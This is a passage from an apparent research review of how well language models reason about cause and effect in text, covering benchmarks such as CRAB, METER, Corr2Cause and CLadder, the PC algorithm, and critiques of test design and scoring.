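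Researchers could also penalise mistakes on clear cases more than mistakes on disputed ones, as *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) proposes. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, and their X-ray study shows why. When all five labellers agreed about whether an image showed a medical device such as a tube or pacemaker, the other radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98 and beat GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 by more than 22 points. When the labellers split three to two, the radiologists' score fell to 0.72, and the models, at about 0.76, appeared better.

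Romanou and colleagues collected about 21,300 individual scores for CRAB, enough to do the same for causal strength. The most informative questions would be those on which nearly all the workers agreed. If today's models still failed on those questions when given the workers' definitions, the scoring could not explain the failures.

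## Does the length of the text explain the failures?

Text length probably doesn't explain much of the poor CRAB scores. The 2026 survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* repeats the common explanation that news reports are long while COPA questions run to a sentence or two. But Romanou and colleagues cut every article to about 250 words before they paired any events, so a question comes with about 250 words of text when both events are in one article and about 500 when they are in two. On the four-class task, GPT-4 scored only one point lower with two articles than with one.

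Failures on long texts may be due to other difficulties that tend to come with length. The relevant facts may be scattered across several reports, or the text may contradict what a model learned in training. Researchers have tested all of these, but mostly by asking whether one event caused another or which event caused an outcome. Their results show how well models identify causes in a text, which is only part of judging how strong a cause is.

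### Length on its own

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test in *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework and Actual Causality*. They took news articles in which annotators had already marked which pairs of events were causal, and grouped the pairs by article length. Longer articles usually mention more events and put them further apart. To separate the effect of length from these two factors, they used only articles with 20 to 40 events and gave each length group the same mix of distances between the paired events. Each group has 800 pairs, half of them causal, so guessing scores 50%.

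The models classified each pair as causal or non-causal. In the table, accuracy is in per cent, and "lean" is a model's accuracy on causal pairs minus its accuracy on non-causal ones. A positive lean means the model labels pairs as causal too readily.

| Model | Accuracy, under 300 words | 300–600 | 600–1,000 | Lean, under 300 words | 300–600 | 600–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.6 | 70.3 | 64.1 | +4.2 | +20.3 | +46.8 |
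| GPT-4.1 nano | 63.8 | 68.3 | 67.3 | −41.5 | −5.7 | +8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.5 | 63.7 | 65.3 | −8.0 | +8.0 | +29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.0 | 70.8 | 69.7 | −26.5 | +13.5 | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.3 | 72.1 | 71.3 | −49.3 | −23.2 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 14B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 58.2 | 56.3 | 53.4 | +35.6 | +41.8 | +44.7 |

CRAB's texts fall within the first two length groups. From the first group to the second, no model's score fell by more than 2 points, and three models' scores rose. Above 600 words, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell by 6 points, and the other models' scores changed by 3 points or less.

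Length did change which mistakes the models made. In every row of the results table, the lean toward calling pairs causal rises with length, though Zhao and colleagues stress that models have different biases. In articles of 600 to 1,000 words, GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised about 87% of the causal pairs but only about 41% of the non-causal ones.

The reason may be how crowded the text is with events, rather than its length. An article with 20 to 40 events is much more crowded at 250 words than at 900. When Zhao and colleagues fixed the length at 600 to 1,000 words, the models' bias shifted the other way, and all six said yes less readily with 40 to 60 events than with fewer than 20. Five of the six were also more accurate on the more eventful articles, so having more events to track did not make the task harder.

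These are small or older models, and no article exceeded 1,000 words. Within that range, length alone does not produce a gap nearly as large as the one between COPA and CRAB.

### Evidence scattered across many reports

*SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a competition with 2,831 questions about 60 news topics from 2016 to 2025, used far longer texts. Each topic comes with about 20 articles, which average 28,047 tokens in total (a token is a word or part of a word), roughly forty times as much text as two CRAB articles. The organisers also added articles that share keywords with the topic but are unrelated to the event.

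Each question names an event and offers four possible causes, one or more of which may be correct. Only direct causes count. For a severe flood, prolonged heavy rain is correct, but global warming, a background factor, is not. In one question, videos of Shinzo Abe's assassination spread on social media. The correct cause is that a man fired twice at Abe. The wrong options include the gunman's arrest and his use of a handmade gun.

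An answer scores 1 if it names exactly the right causes, 0.5 if it names some of them and nothing else, and 0 if it includes any wrong option. Suppose one option is certainly correct and a second has probability p of also being correct. Including the second option scores p on average, and leaving it out scores 0.5p + (1 − p), or 1 − 0.5p. The scoring therefore favors caution, since including the second option raises the average score only if p is above two-thirds.

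A system can also do well without finding every cause. In the questions released for training and development, 56.4% have a single correct cause. A system that always named exactly one correct cause would score 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.78. Picking one option at random would score about 0.27.

Before the competition, Cao and colleagues tested three models on 200 questions, once with all the articles and once with a short timeline that Gemini 2.0 had written from them:

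| Model | All articles | Timeline summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.7 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 53.7 | 60.7 |
| GLM-4 | 58.1 | 60.4 |

They conclude that long, noisy evidence substantially hurts models, but the measured effect is more modest. Replacing 28,000 tokens with a summary raised scores by about 2 points for GPT-4 and GLM-4, which could easily be chance on 200 questions, and by 7 for Qwen. The summaries may have left out some evidence, in which case the comparison understates the harm from reading the full articles. Even so, GPT-4 missed about 30% of the available points with the summaries, so most of its errors had another source.

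The best competitors did much better. The winning team, AILS-NTUA, scored 0.95 with a system that retrieved relevant passages, had a language model reason over them several times, and then checked the answers for consistency. The next two teams scored 0.91 and 0.90. Several strong systems picked out evidence before they answered, which suggests that scattered evidence does make the task harder but that engineering can mostly solve the problem. CausalMinds scored 0.88 with a simpler method, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on the training questions with the options shuffled. The weakest of the 19 ranked systems scored 0.30, about the level of guessing.

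These scores are surprisingly high for a test on which people disagreed. Three annotators sorted each pair of events into no, moderate or strong causal relation, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51, higher than the 0.28 among CRAB's workers but below the usual minimum of 0.667. Cao and colleagues kept the majority label and dropped pairs on which all three annotators differed. Competitors could also learn from 1,819 training questions where the annotators drew the line between a direct cause and a background factor. Most of the models with published CRAB scores had no such training.

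Language models also helped choose the questions, which may have made the test easier for them. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored every candidate pair from 0 to 100 before any person judged it. Cao and colleagues used disagreement among the three models to find uncertain pairs, and people apparently judged only the remaining pairs. If so, the test left out the cases that models find hardest.

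Events that the three models scored low then served as wrong options, representing background factors. A real cause that all three models underrated could have become a wrong option unless the annotators caught it. Any competitor whose model also underrated that cause would have benefited. CausalMinds, for instance, used GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model from the same family as one of the three scorers. A fairer check would have people label a random sample of pairs without seeing any scores and compare the results.

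The distance between two events within an article seems to matter less than the spread of evidence across articles. In another part of Zhao and colleagues' dataset, three of the six models were about 6 points less accurate when the events were more than 200 words apart than when they were within 50 words. The other three were at least as accurate on the distant pairs. With only 240 pairs in each group, none of these differences is clear. All six models were less likely to say yes to distant pairs. Similarly, GPT-4 on CRAB preferred causes from the same article as the effect.

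### Stories that contradict what the model knows

In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) generated stories whose causal links they controlled. They had a language model invent events, joined the events into a chain, and asked the model for one sentence per link that made clear the later event would not have happened without the earlier one. To check the stories, some of the researchers worked out the chain from the text alone and got it right for 98 of 100 stories. The researchers then asked models whether one event in a story had caused another, directly or indirectly. The main results are for GPT-4o, with further tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B.

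Half of the experiment varied the order in which the events were told. In one chain, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. The forward version tells the events in that order. The reverse version starts with the fundraiser, followed by the wine tasting that made it possible and then the exhibition that led to the tasting. The causal facts are the same, but GPT-4o made many more mistakes on the reverse stories. It tended to treat whatever came first in the text as the cause. Asking it to reason step by step or giving it worked examples did not help much, even though one of the examples was a story told backwards.

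This particular weakness probably matters little on CRAB, where the earlier event is always the candidate cause.

The other half of the experiment tested whether models answer according to a story when it conflicts with their stored knowledge. In one story, a stressful job causes lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful, which sharpens her thinking. A model asked whether the stressful job led to greater happiness should say yes, because that follows from the story. GPT-4o did well when the story agreed with its stored knowledge and poorly when it did not.

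Yamin and colleagues repeated this with causal links from CauseNet, a large collection of cause-effect claims from the web. They asked GPT-4o beforehand which links it would find unusual, such as streambank erosion causing higher prices. Some stories joined the links with sentences written by GPT-4o, and others used the original web sentences. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent. For the last column, GPT-4o put all the events in causal order, and the researchers took the answer from that order.

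| Stories | Fits stored knowledge? | Direct question | Step by step | Causal order extracted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o | Yes | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Written by GPT-4o | No | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Web sentences | Yes | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Web sentences | No | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

The fall from 99.8% to 67.2% is strong evidence that a model's stored knowledge can override a clear text. The lower figure for web sentences is harder to interpret, because some of those stories are barely coherent. One is supposed to show that bankruptcy leads to bad credit, then rejection, then anger. But the rejection is a bank refusing a loan, and the angry person is a workplace bully who resents personal rejection, so a careful reader could reasonably deny that the bankruptcy made the bully angry.

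When a story was told backwards or conflicted with stored knowledge, GPT-4o's accuracy fell as the number of events grew. Otherwise, its accuracy held up much better. Longer stories therefore seem to make a model rely more on its shortcuts, which does little harm when the shortcuts happen to give the right answer. However, Yamin and colleagues did not vary length separately from the number of events.

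Extracting the causal order first almost removed these failures. Yamin and colleagues conjecture that building the whole order forces a model to read the entire story, while a question about one pair lets it answer from habit. In support, GPT-4o's direct answers often contradicted the order it had extracted. When the researchers gave that order back to GPT-4o along with the story, the gain on reverse stories disappeared, even though the order in the prompt was correct.

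Part of the method's advantage comes from its prompt, though. In the CauseNet tests, the prompt listed all the events and told GPT-4o to arrange them in a single chain. The model only had to decide which events came earlier, not whether two of them, such as a stressful job and happiness, were connected at all. In the same tests, extraction brought no significant improvement on stories with confounders and colliders, where events do not form a single chain. With ordinary news, no one can know in advance that the events form one chain.

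Models do not always rely on stored knowledge, either. Zhao and colleagues added a false hint to their questions, telling the model that two events were causally related when they were not, or the reverse. Accuracy dropped sharply, and Qwen2.5-14B's fell to as low as 1% on causal pairs. A direct statement next to the question may sway models more easily than a story that implies the same thing.

Conflict of this kind is also fairly rare. GPT-4o judged only about 5% of the CauseNet links unusual, so poor performance on such links can explain only a small part of its errors on everyday reports.

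### Three kinds of question about one short passage

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, ACL 2026) tests models with different questions about the same text. Its 4,145 passages average only 229 tokens, and each comes with three multiple-choice questions, one for each of Pearl's levels. At the lowest level, which the paper calls causal discovery, the model has to identify a cause or effect that the passage reports. The other two questions are about an intervention and a counterfactual.

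In their example, a blocked artery damages a man's heart. The passage gives the cause of the damage, describes a procedure that reopens blocked arteries, and reports that doctors left the blockage untreated for four hours. The three questions are what caused the poor blood supply to the heart, what the procedure would achieve, and whether earlier detection would have reduced the damage.

Li and colleagues tried to keep models from relying on stored knowledge. They showed each cause and effect to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and a large Qwen model without the passage, and kept a pair only if all three judged that it had no inherent causal link. In one pair they kept, permit problems caused the band Godflesh to miss a concert, which would be hard to guess without the passage.

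These are scores in per cent, without worked examples. Each question has five options, so guessing scores 20%.

| Model | Cause or effect in the passage | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3 | 71.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| Humans | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

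Length cannot explain the drop from left to right, because every row compares questions about the same passages. Human scores, from five students who each answered questions on 100 passages, fell by only 5 points, while scores for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro all fell by between 20 and 21. Li and colleagues argue that reasoning models hold up better at the higher levels. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o at every level, but its score fell just as much as the level rose.

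Finding a stated cause in a short passage is now nearly a solved problem, and a model with 4 billion parameters does it as well as one with 32 billion. METER asks what caused an event and lists the options, so the model can assume that one of them is right. Yamin and colleagues asked whether there was a link at all, and GPT-4o failed on stories that clashed with its knowledge. This difference in the questions may explain why models did well on METER even though its filter also removed pairs that they would expect to be linked. Models also did much better on COPA when they chose between options than when they answered yes or no.

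The wrong options in METER belong to four types, so each mistake shows how a model went astray. The following counts for Gemini 3 Flash are estimates from the published percentages:

| Type of mistake | Cause or effect in the passage | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true fact from the passage that is irrelevant | 193 | 204 | 230 |
| A claim that the passage does not support | 122 | 438 | 705 |
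| A claim that contradicts the passage or the question | 51 | 172 | 367 |
| Cause and effect the wrong way round | 57 | 139 | 93 |

Li and colleagues conclude that irrelevant facts distract models at the lowest level, and that models become less faithful to the passage at higher levels. The counts for Gemini 3 Flash differ slightly from this account. Irrelevant facts misled it about equally often at every level, while unsupported claims became nearly six times as common. Both kinds of mistake increased for the smaller Qwen3-4B. The pattern also depends on the prompt. When Gemini 3 Flash reasoned step by step, irrelevant facts accounted for about a third of its counterfactual mistakes, up from a sixth.

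Distraction by true but irrelevant facts is the failure most likely to carry over to CRAB, where all the events come from one news story and many are related but don't cause one another.

Li and colleagues tested whether models use the passage by marking the evidence for 500 questions and measuring how much it contributed to the option Qwen3-4B chose. On questions about stated causes, the evidence contributed an average of 0.169 when the model was right and 0.125 when it was wrong. On counterfactual questions, the averages were lower and nearly the same (0.110 and 0.099). The model seemed to answer counterfactual questions mostly from their wording and what it already knew.

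They then put the relevant evidence in the prompt as a separate item, which raised scores by 3 points on causal discovery, 2.5 on intervention and 4.6 on counterfactual questions. These gains are small compared with the drop in scores between levels. Most of the difficulty with hypothetical questions therefore lies in working out what follows from the evidence, not in finding it.

Some official answers at the higher levels may be wrong. The answer to a hypothetical question is not in the passage, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the official answers and people then edited and filtered them. Human scores above 90% suggest that most of these answers are sound.

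### Changing how a model reads

If models answer from habit, a better procedure might help them even when the text stays the same. Zhao and colleagues replaced the question of whether one event caused another with a comparison of two situations. In one of their examples, police charge a man with murder and he is then remanded in custody. Their method has three steps:

- Ask about the situation as it happened, and let P1 be the share of answers in which the charge led to custody.
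- Ask whether the man would still be in custody if nobody had charged him, with every event that the charge did not affect left unchanged. P2 is the share of answers that say yes.
- Subtract. If P1 − P2 is above zero, call the charge a cause.

The method pools five answers to each question from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answers yes too readily, and five from Qwen2.5-14B, which answers no too readily. If 9 of the 10 answers to the first question and 3 of the 10 to the second were yes, the proportions would differ by 0.6 and the method would count the charge as a cause.

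The method averaged 72.5% on the texts grouped by length, compared with 69.3% for the best single model and 69.1% for a simple vote between the same two models. Its accuracy on causal and non-causal pairs also differed by less, 11.6 points compared with 28.7 for the vote. So the improvement does not come only from combining two models with opposite biases.

The procedure stays fairly close to direct questioning. For P1, the model still has to judge whether the earlier event caused the later one. For P2, it applies the simple test of whether the effect would have happened anyway, so in the poisoned tea case the method would tend to clear Sharon of causing Victoria's death.

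P1 − P2 resembles the difference in probability that Sprenger defends as a measure of causal strength. Zhao and colleagues used only the sign of P1 − P2. Comparing its size with CRAB's human scores would be a natural next experiment, although a share of 10 answers reflects how consistently the models answer as much as how likely the effect was.

Koupaee and colleagues tried a different procedure on CRAB itself. They gave four copies of a model different instructions for finding causal links in an article. One looked at the order of events, one at people or things that two events share, one at whether one event would have happened without the other, and one at unstated common knowledge. The copies read each other's arguments for up to three rounds, and then another copy judged the arguments and wrote the final causal graph.

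These are macro-F1 scores on pairs from the same article, with a simple split between causal and non-causal:

| Method | Llama 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole graph in one answer | 62.1 | 68.0 |
| One pair at a time | 56.4 | 74.5 |
| Four specialists, no discussion | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| Four specialists with discussion | 72.0 | 77.5 |

Asking GPT-4o for the whole graph at once gave its worst score, so the graph alone was not what helped. In Yamin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a single request for the causal order gave nearly perfect results. With news articles, the events may not all form one chain, so the model had to decide which links exist.

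For GPT-4o, discussion mattered more than specialisation. Four copies without special roles scored 73.8 when they discussed their answers, and removing any one specialist from the full team lowered the score by 2 to 3 points. Discussion did not always improve the specialists' answers. The specialist that checked whether one event would have happened without the other changed its answer on 22% of its links, and two-thirds of those changes were wrong.

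The prompts also told the specialists that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Philosophers dispute that rule, but it suits this test because indirect causes are medium links on CRAB's scale, which count as causal. The rule may account for part of the gain.

Koupaee and colleagues note that their method does not capture causal strength. In their graphs an arrow is either present or absent, so a minor contribution and a decisive one look the same.

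## Why are problems with many interacting variables hard?

A problem with two variables has only one link to judge, but a problem with six has fifteen, and a fact about one link can settle the direction of another. Language models lose track of these connections when they reason in long prose, and they make fewer mistakes if they write the links down as a graph before they answer. The events in a CRAB story also affect one another, so this difficulty might help explain the models' poor scores on CRAB.

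The best evidence comes from the Corr2Cause benchmark, which Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* to test causal reasoning without stored knowledge. Each question describes a closed system of two to six variables, known only by letters. It lists which variables correlate and which are independent, either outright or among cases where certain other variables have the same values. The model must decide whether a causal claim follows from the list, for example that A directly causes C or that A and C have a common effect. The answer is yes or no, although CausalEval's version had three options. Knowing that hammers break toes doesn't help, because A and C could be anything.

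### A case with three variables

Suppose A and B are independent, and each of them correlates with C. Lightning, arson and forest fires are related in this way. C must have a link to A and a link to B, and A and B have no link to each other. That leaves four possible graphs:

| Graph | A and B overall | A and B when C is the same |
|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | correlated | independent |
| A ← C ← B | correlated | independent |
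| A ← C → B | correlated | independent |
| A → C ← B | independent | correlated |

Only the graph with C as a collider fits the facts, so the claim that A directly causes C is correct.

Suppose A and B correlate but become independent when C is held fixed. The chains A → C → B and B → C → A both fit, and so does the graph in which C causes both A and B. A causes C in the first graph, but C causes A in the other two, so neither claim follows. A claim counts as true only if it holds in every graph that fits the facts, so a model that stops after finding one plausible graph can easily get the answer wrong.

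The reasoning holds only if the system has no hidden variables, since an unlisted variable could cause both A and C. Independence must also mean that a link is missing, not that two effects cancel out. For example, a drug that raised blood pressure directly and lowered it by the same amount through weight loss would look unrelated to blood pressure.

### The PC algorithm

For larger systems, statisticians use procedures such as the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. A Corr2Cause question with five variables, which Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) print in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, shows how it works. The claim is that A and C have at least one common effect. The question also states which pairs are independent, and which variables have to stay fixed for that to hold:

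| Independent pair | Variables that stay fixed |
|---|---|
| A, B | none |
| B, D | A, C |
| D, E | A, C |
| C, E | A, B |

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Link every pair of variables, then erase the link between any two that are independent under some condition. Ten links become six: A–C, A–D, A–E, B–C, B–E and C–D.
2. Find the colliders. If two unlinked variables share a neighbour, and that neighbour is not part of the condition that made them independent, both arrows point at the neighbour. A and B share the neighbours C and E and are independent without any condition, which gives A → C ← B and A → E ← B.
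3. Add every arrow that has only one possible direction. These are Meek's rules. An arrow from D to C would make C a collider between B and D, which step 2 ruled out, so the arrow is C → D. An arrow from D to A would then complete a loop (A → C → D → A), so the arrow is A → D.
4. Check the claim in every graph that is still possible. Only one remains here, and in it D is an effect of both A and C, so the answer is yes.

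Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model, got this question wrong even though its prompt explained the algorithm. It wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning but wrongly erased the link between A and D in step 1. That single mistake hid the common effect, and the model answered no.

According to the survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), with real data the algorithm also becomes impractical when most variables are linked, and its original version can give different graphs depending on the order in which it processes the variables. Corr2Cause gives the independencies as facts, which removes any uncertainty about the data.

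### How fast the possibilities grow

Two variables can have an arrow in either direction or no arrow. Three variables form three pairs, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Two of those are loops, which leaves 25 possible graphs. The number of possible independence facts also grows, because each pair may be independent given any combination of the other variables.

| Variables | Pairs | Possible graphs | Possible independence facts |
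|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 25 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 543 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 29,281 | 80 |
| 6 | 15 | 3,781,503 | 240 |

A model following the PC algorithm has to keep track of up to 15 links, the condition that removed each missing link, and the arrows that follow, but it doesn't have to list the millions of graphs in the table. Even then, the facts often fit more than one graph. Jin and colleagues counted 5,984 different shapes of graph with six variables, and on average 2.7 of them share the same set of independencies.

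### The results from 2023

Jin and colleagues tested 17 models. Only about 15% of the claims in the test set are true, so a model that always answered no would be right about 85% of the time. They therefore used the F1 score for the true claims as their main measure. GPT-4 scored 29.1, compared with about 26 for a model that always answered yes. The best score was 33.4, from a version of BART, a small, older model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

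Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own training questions seemed to solve the problem. Jin and colleagues then changed the test questions without changing the right answers. In one version they reworded the claims, and in another they reversed the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. The table gives F1 scores after fine-tuning. Its RoBERTa and BART models had first been trained on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

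| Model | Original questions | Reworded claims | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 94.3 | 56.0 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 92.0 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |

The models had learned how the training questions looked more than how to reason about them. One clue was probably the alphabetical order of the variable names. To keep loops out of their graphs, Jin and colleagues let arrows run only from an earlier variable to a later one. If the letters follow the same order, a later letter never causes an earlier one, and a model can learn to reject every claim that it does. In the master's thesis *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka (2025) found that none of the 194 test examples for one of the six types of claim was true, which fits this explanation.

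Reversing the alphabet would make that clue misleading, which seems to explain RoBERTa's mistakes. On one type of claim about indirect causes, it recognised every true claim in the original test but 18% after the renaming.

### Newer models

Corr2Cause, unlike COPA, e-CARE and CRAB, has published scores for 2026 models. The models in this table were not fine-tuned on Corr2Cause. GPT-4 received a plain question in 2023, while the prompts for the other models explained the PC algorithm. In the last column, the model either worked through the algorithm in four separate prompts or wrote out the graph in a fixed format before judging the claim.

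| Model | F1, one prompt | F1, in stages or with a graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29.1 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.4 | 88.6 |

Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) report the scores for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) had already tried prompting models one step at a time in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*. That helped all five of their models, but most still scored below 50, so the reasoning models account for much of the later improvement.

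Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar also scored each stage. o3-mini found the links (F1 of 1.00) and the colliders (0.99) almost perfectly, then scored 0.95 on Meek's rules and 0.84 on the final judgment of the claim. Some of the final errors come from earlier stages, but the biggest drop is at the last stage, where the model has to consider every graph that still fits.

Sun and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3.5-27B, which read graphs well and had trouble mostly with building them. When they gave it the correct graph for 128 questions, its accuracy rose from 93.0% to 96.9%. The whole gain came from six questions on which it had failed to produce a usable graph of its own. In another test, they hid the original facts and replaced the correct graph with one that reversed the answer. The model changed its answer to match in 173 of 192 cases.

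Several of their comparisons show that the improvement comes from the written graph. When Qwen wrote its first-stage analysis as ordinary prose, its F1 score was 67.6, lower than the 73.0 it got from a single prompt in the same set of runs. When the prompt asked for a graph without explaining the PC algorithm, the score fell to 36.2. So the model could follow the algorithm but did not reliably apply it without instructions.

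These newer models also do well after the changes that ruined the fine-tuned models' results. With a single prompt, Qwen scored 72.3 after the renaming and 75.4 after the rewording. The "terra" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, tested with the graph method, answered about 91% of the 1,162 questions correctly. The method produced no answer for 64 questions, which counted as wrong, and the model was right on about 96% of the others.

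### When the graph comes with the question

CLadder looks similar to Corr2Cause but leaves out the hardest part, which is working out the causal graph. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), the benchmark's software starts from a causal graph of yes-or-no variables and a query, calculates the answer, and uses a template to turn everything into a story. The model receives the graph and the probabilities, so it only has to pick the right formula and calculate.

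A made-up query in this style shows why the graph matters. Does an evening class raise students' chances of passing an exam? The pass rates are:

| | Skipped the class | Took the class |
|---|---|---|
| Does not study at home | 30% | 40% |
| Studies at home | 80% | 90% |

Of the students who skipped the class, 70% study at home, compared with 30% of those who took it. The overall pass rates are therefore 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 80% = 65% without the class and 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 90% = 55% with it.

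Suppose the graph has an arrow from studying to the class, because students who already study at home see no need for lessons. Studying is then a confounder, so we should compare students with the same study habits. The class adds 10 points in both groups, so the answer is yes.

If instead the class affects studying, because students who take lessons stop working at home, then studying is a mediator and the lost study time is part of the class's effect. The right comparison is 55% with 65%, and the answer is no.

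No amount of data on these three variables could show which graph is right, because every pair correlates under every condition. That information has to be supplied, and CLadder supplies it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) likewise argues that such tests generally measure how accurately a model carries out an inference when the question contains everything it needs.

That probably explains much of the difference for reasoning models, whose training rewards long calculations with one right answer. In early 2025, o3-mini scored 92.2% on CLadder but had an F1 score of 66.3 on Corr2Cause. Using different measures exaggerates the contrast a little, since o3-mini's plain accuracy on Corr2Cause was 90.1%. But always answering no gets about 85%, so o3-mini closed only about a third of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

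Some of the CLadder scores may also come from patterns in the questions, as Clarke and colleagues argue. They fine-tuned four open models that had scored between 52% and 64% on their new CLadder questions. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 training examples and above 94% after 16,000. The smallest model has 3 billion parameters and the largest 32 billion, yet they improved at about the same rate. If the training had taught them causal reasoning, the larger model should have learned faster.

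### From four variables to eight

In the thesis, Kadziolka tested how often older models got every link right in step 1 of the PC algorithm, before any arrows:

| Model | 4 variables | 5 variables | 6 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 64% | 22% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 50% | 10% |

As with CRAB's causal frames, part of this fall is arithmetic, because larger graphs have more links to get right. If GPT-4o's errors are independent, its score with four variables implies that it judged about 99.1% of pairs correctly. At that rate it would get 88% of the six-variable graphs right. It got 54% right, which corresponds to judging 96% of pairs correctly, so each judgment also became less reliable.

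A single statement that two variables are independent is enough to remove the link between them, but Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar found that Llama 3.3 often kept the link unless the text repeated that the variables were independent. The links it got wrong had an average of 2.9 independence statements about them, compared with 4.1 for those it got right. It also made more mistakes when the statements had longer conditions.

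*Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (2026) argues that performance often collapses when a graph exceeds a model's capacity, instead of declining gradually. Small tests by Sun and colleagues are consistent with this. With a single prompt, Qwen3.5-27B recognised about 72% of the true claims in Corr2Cause but only 18% in a new set with seven variables. When it wrote out the graph first, it recognised 87% of the seven-variable claims. With eight variables, it recognised 2 of the 20 true claims from a single prompt and 12 after writing out the graph. However, the new questions used different kinds of graphs, and the prompt and answer together could not exceed 32,768 tokens, so some of the longer reasoning may have been cut off.

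*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) claims that the failure is built into how models learn. Roy and Parbhoo prove that a certain class of predictors can't reliably separate two problems that look nearly the same, and argue that fine-tuned and prompted models belong to this class. Their main example, which compares a chain with a common cause, doesn't support the claim. The two structures produce exactly the same independencies, so their correct Corr2Cause answers are the same and a model doesn't need to tell them apart.

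One paper proposes asking the model what would happen if someone changed each variable, then having a separate program update the odds of each possible causal graph. This method involves no actual experiments, so the model can only base its answers on the same list of correlations. The paper's larger benchmark has 18,000 questions with 7 to 24 variables, and the answer to all of them is no, so a program that always answered no would get every one right. Newer models also score better when only the prompt is changed, which is hard to reconcile with a built-in limit.

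### Larger networks with real names

Unlike Corr2Cause, which deliberately removes stored knowledge, *CausalBN-Bench* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lets models use it. The study tested 19 language models on 15 networks that researchers use to test causal discovery. The networks have between 5 and 109 variables and cover subjects such as lung disease and car insurance. The study gave the models the variables' names, sometimes with encyclopedia descriptions or 500 rows of data, and compared the results with those of statistical algorithms.

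On the small networks, the best models came close to traditional algorithms. Above 50 variables, they often scored less than half as high as the algorithms. They found most of the correct arrows but added many wrong ones. Descriptions helped only when the names were clear, which suggests that the models relied on what they already knew about the subjects. The networks have been public for years, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

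The models in CausalBN-Bench handled chains well and colliders badly, and the models in CRAB also did worst on colliders. But CausalBN-Bench tested no model newer than GPT-4 Turbo, and this weakness may have faded since. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) reports that many current models apply fairly consistent rules to small graphs with a collider, and that irrelevant details and abstract names hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro.

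### Letting the model experiment

Experiments can distinguish between causal structures that correlations alone can't. For example, changing A changes B if A causes C and C causes B, but not if C causes both. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use experiments this way. Its software simulates a laboratory in which hidden equations connect a crystal's properties, such as its temperature and radiation, with its frequency. The model sees earlier measurements and may run a limited number of experiments on one crystal. It must then predict the frequency of another crystal that follows the same equations, and write down the causal graph and the equation for the frequency.

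With only measurements, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort, predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of the labs with six variables, but its F1 score for the arrows in the causal graph was 0.47. With a mixture of measurements and experiments, it predicted 80% correctly and its F1 score rose to 0.80. There were no more than about 50 labs of each size, so the difference in predictions could be chance, but the improvement in the F1 score is too large to dismiss as chance.

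In many of the labs, the frequency is a weighted sum of its direct causes, so a model that fits those weights can predict it without knowing how the other properties affect one another. The low score for the arrows in the graph is therefore weaker evidence about the prediction than it seems.

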